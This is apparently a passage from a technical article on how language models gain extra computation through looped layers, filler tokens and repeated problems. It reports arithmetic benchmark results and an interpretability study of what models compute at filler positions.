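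The diffusion models of Lee and colleagues show that a GSM8K score may have little to do with arithmetic. A 14-layer model with two looped layers scored up to 8.5 points higher than a model of the same size without a loop, and 2.7 to 3.4 points higher than a 21-layer model that used similar compute per training step. But these models had learned to answer by writing short Python programs. Python does the arithmetic in such programs, so the loop probably helped the model set up the problem.

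Tests on plain sums are rarer. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares six small architectures, including an ordinary transformer, trained to add numbers of one to eight digits. All six predicted every digit correctly at these lengths. At 32 digits, they predicted only 15% to 17% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, even though they were given the correct earlier digits for each prediction.

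One of the looped versions did much better than the ordinary transformer on long chains of modular arithmetic, where each result feeds into the next operation. On expressions of length 63, it averaged 67% and the transformer averaged 24%. However, its results varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

This contrast fits the theory, since a longer chain of operations may need more successive steps, while adding two longer numbers does not. The failure at 32 digits more likely comes from trouble lining up the columns. Abacus embeddings make that easier, and in the small models that used them, repeating some layers further improved results on long sums. Repetition can therefore help with plain addition, but mainly once the model can find the right digits.

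### Extra positions instead of extra layers

A model can also do more computation before its answer without running more layers in sequence. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) added meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, after each problem and required models to answer immediately after that text. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 mostly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%.

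The gain was larger on generated arithmetic, where each expression combined six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. Counting to 100 raised the score from 46.8% to 58.7%, and repeating the problem ten times had about the same effect. GPT-4.1 did not improve. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% with neither filler nor repetition, 31.8% with filler, and 68.3% with repeated problems.

The wording of the prompt does not explain the result for Claude. When Greenblatt mentioned filler tokens in the prompt for the competition problems but did not include them, Claude scored 45.8%. Filler made of dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers.

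Filler tokens add positions where the model can calculate in parallel. In (17 × 4) + (23 × 3), one position could compute 68 while another computes 69. But they add no layers, so in a 32-layer model any path from the problem to the answer still contains at most 32, however many filler tokens there are. For a nested expression such as ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) × 2, extra positions give the model no more successive steps. Loops and written steps do:

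| Change to a 32-layer model | Layers in sequence | Additional positions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 16 layers run three times | 64 | 0 |
| 100 filler tokens | 32 | 100 |
| 20 written tokens | Up to 672 | 20 |

Filler may still help on a problem with a long chain of steps, if the chain fits in the available layers but the model lacks room for everything else it must track.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens at the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler had hardly improved DeepSeek V3's score on Greenblatt's arithmetic, but it raised the model's score on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because those positions have no access to the numbers.

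With filler, the logit lens showed the intermediate values of the equations in the same layer order as without it, but spread over more positions. In another task, the models had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number appeared early in the filler and the second later, while the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the lens showed both numbers but not the sum. The lens only detects values that are ready for output, so the model may have formed the correct sums in earlier layers.

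Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on these positions, using problems that add a given number to one fact, such as Mozart's age at death. They replaced the information available to later tokens from the filler with the corresponding information from a problem about a different fact. With 100 dots, the model then gave the other problem's answer in 13% of cases, and that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates. Some of the computation therefore took place at the filler positions, which experiments on the last token alone would miss.
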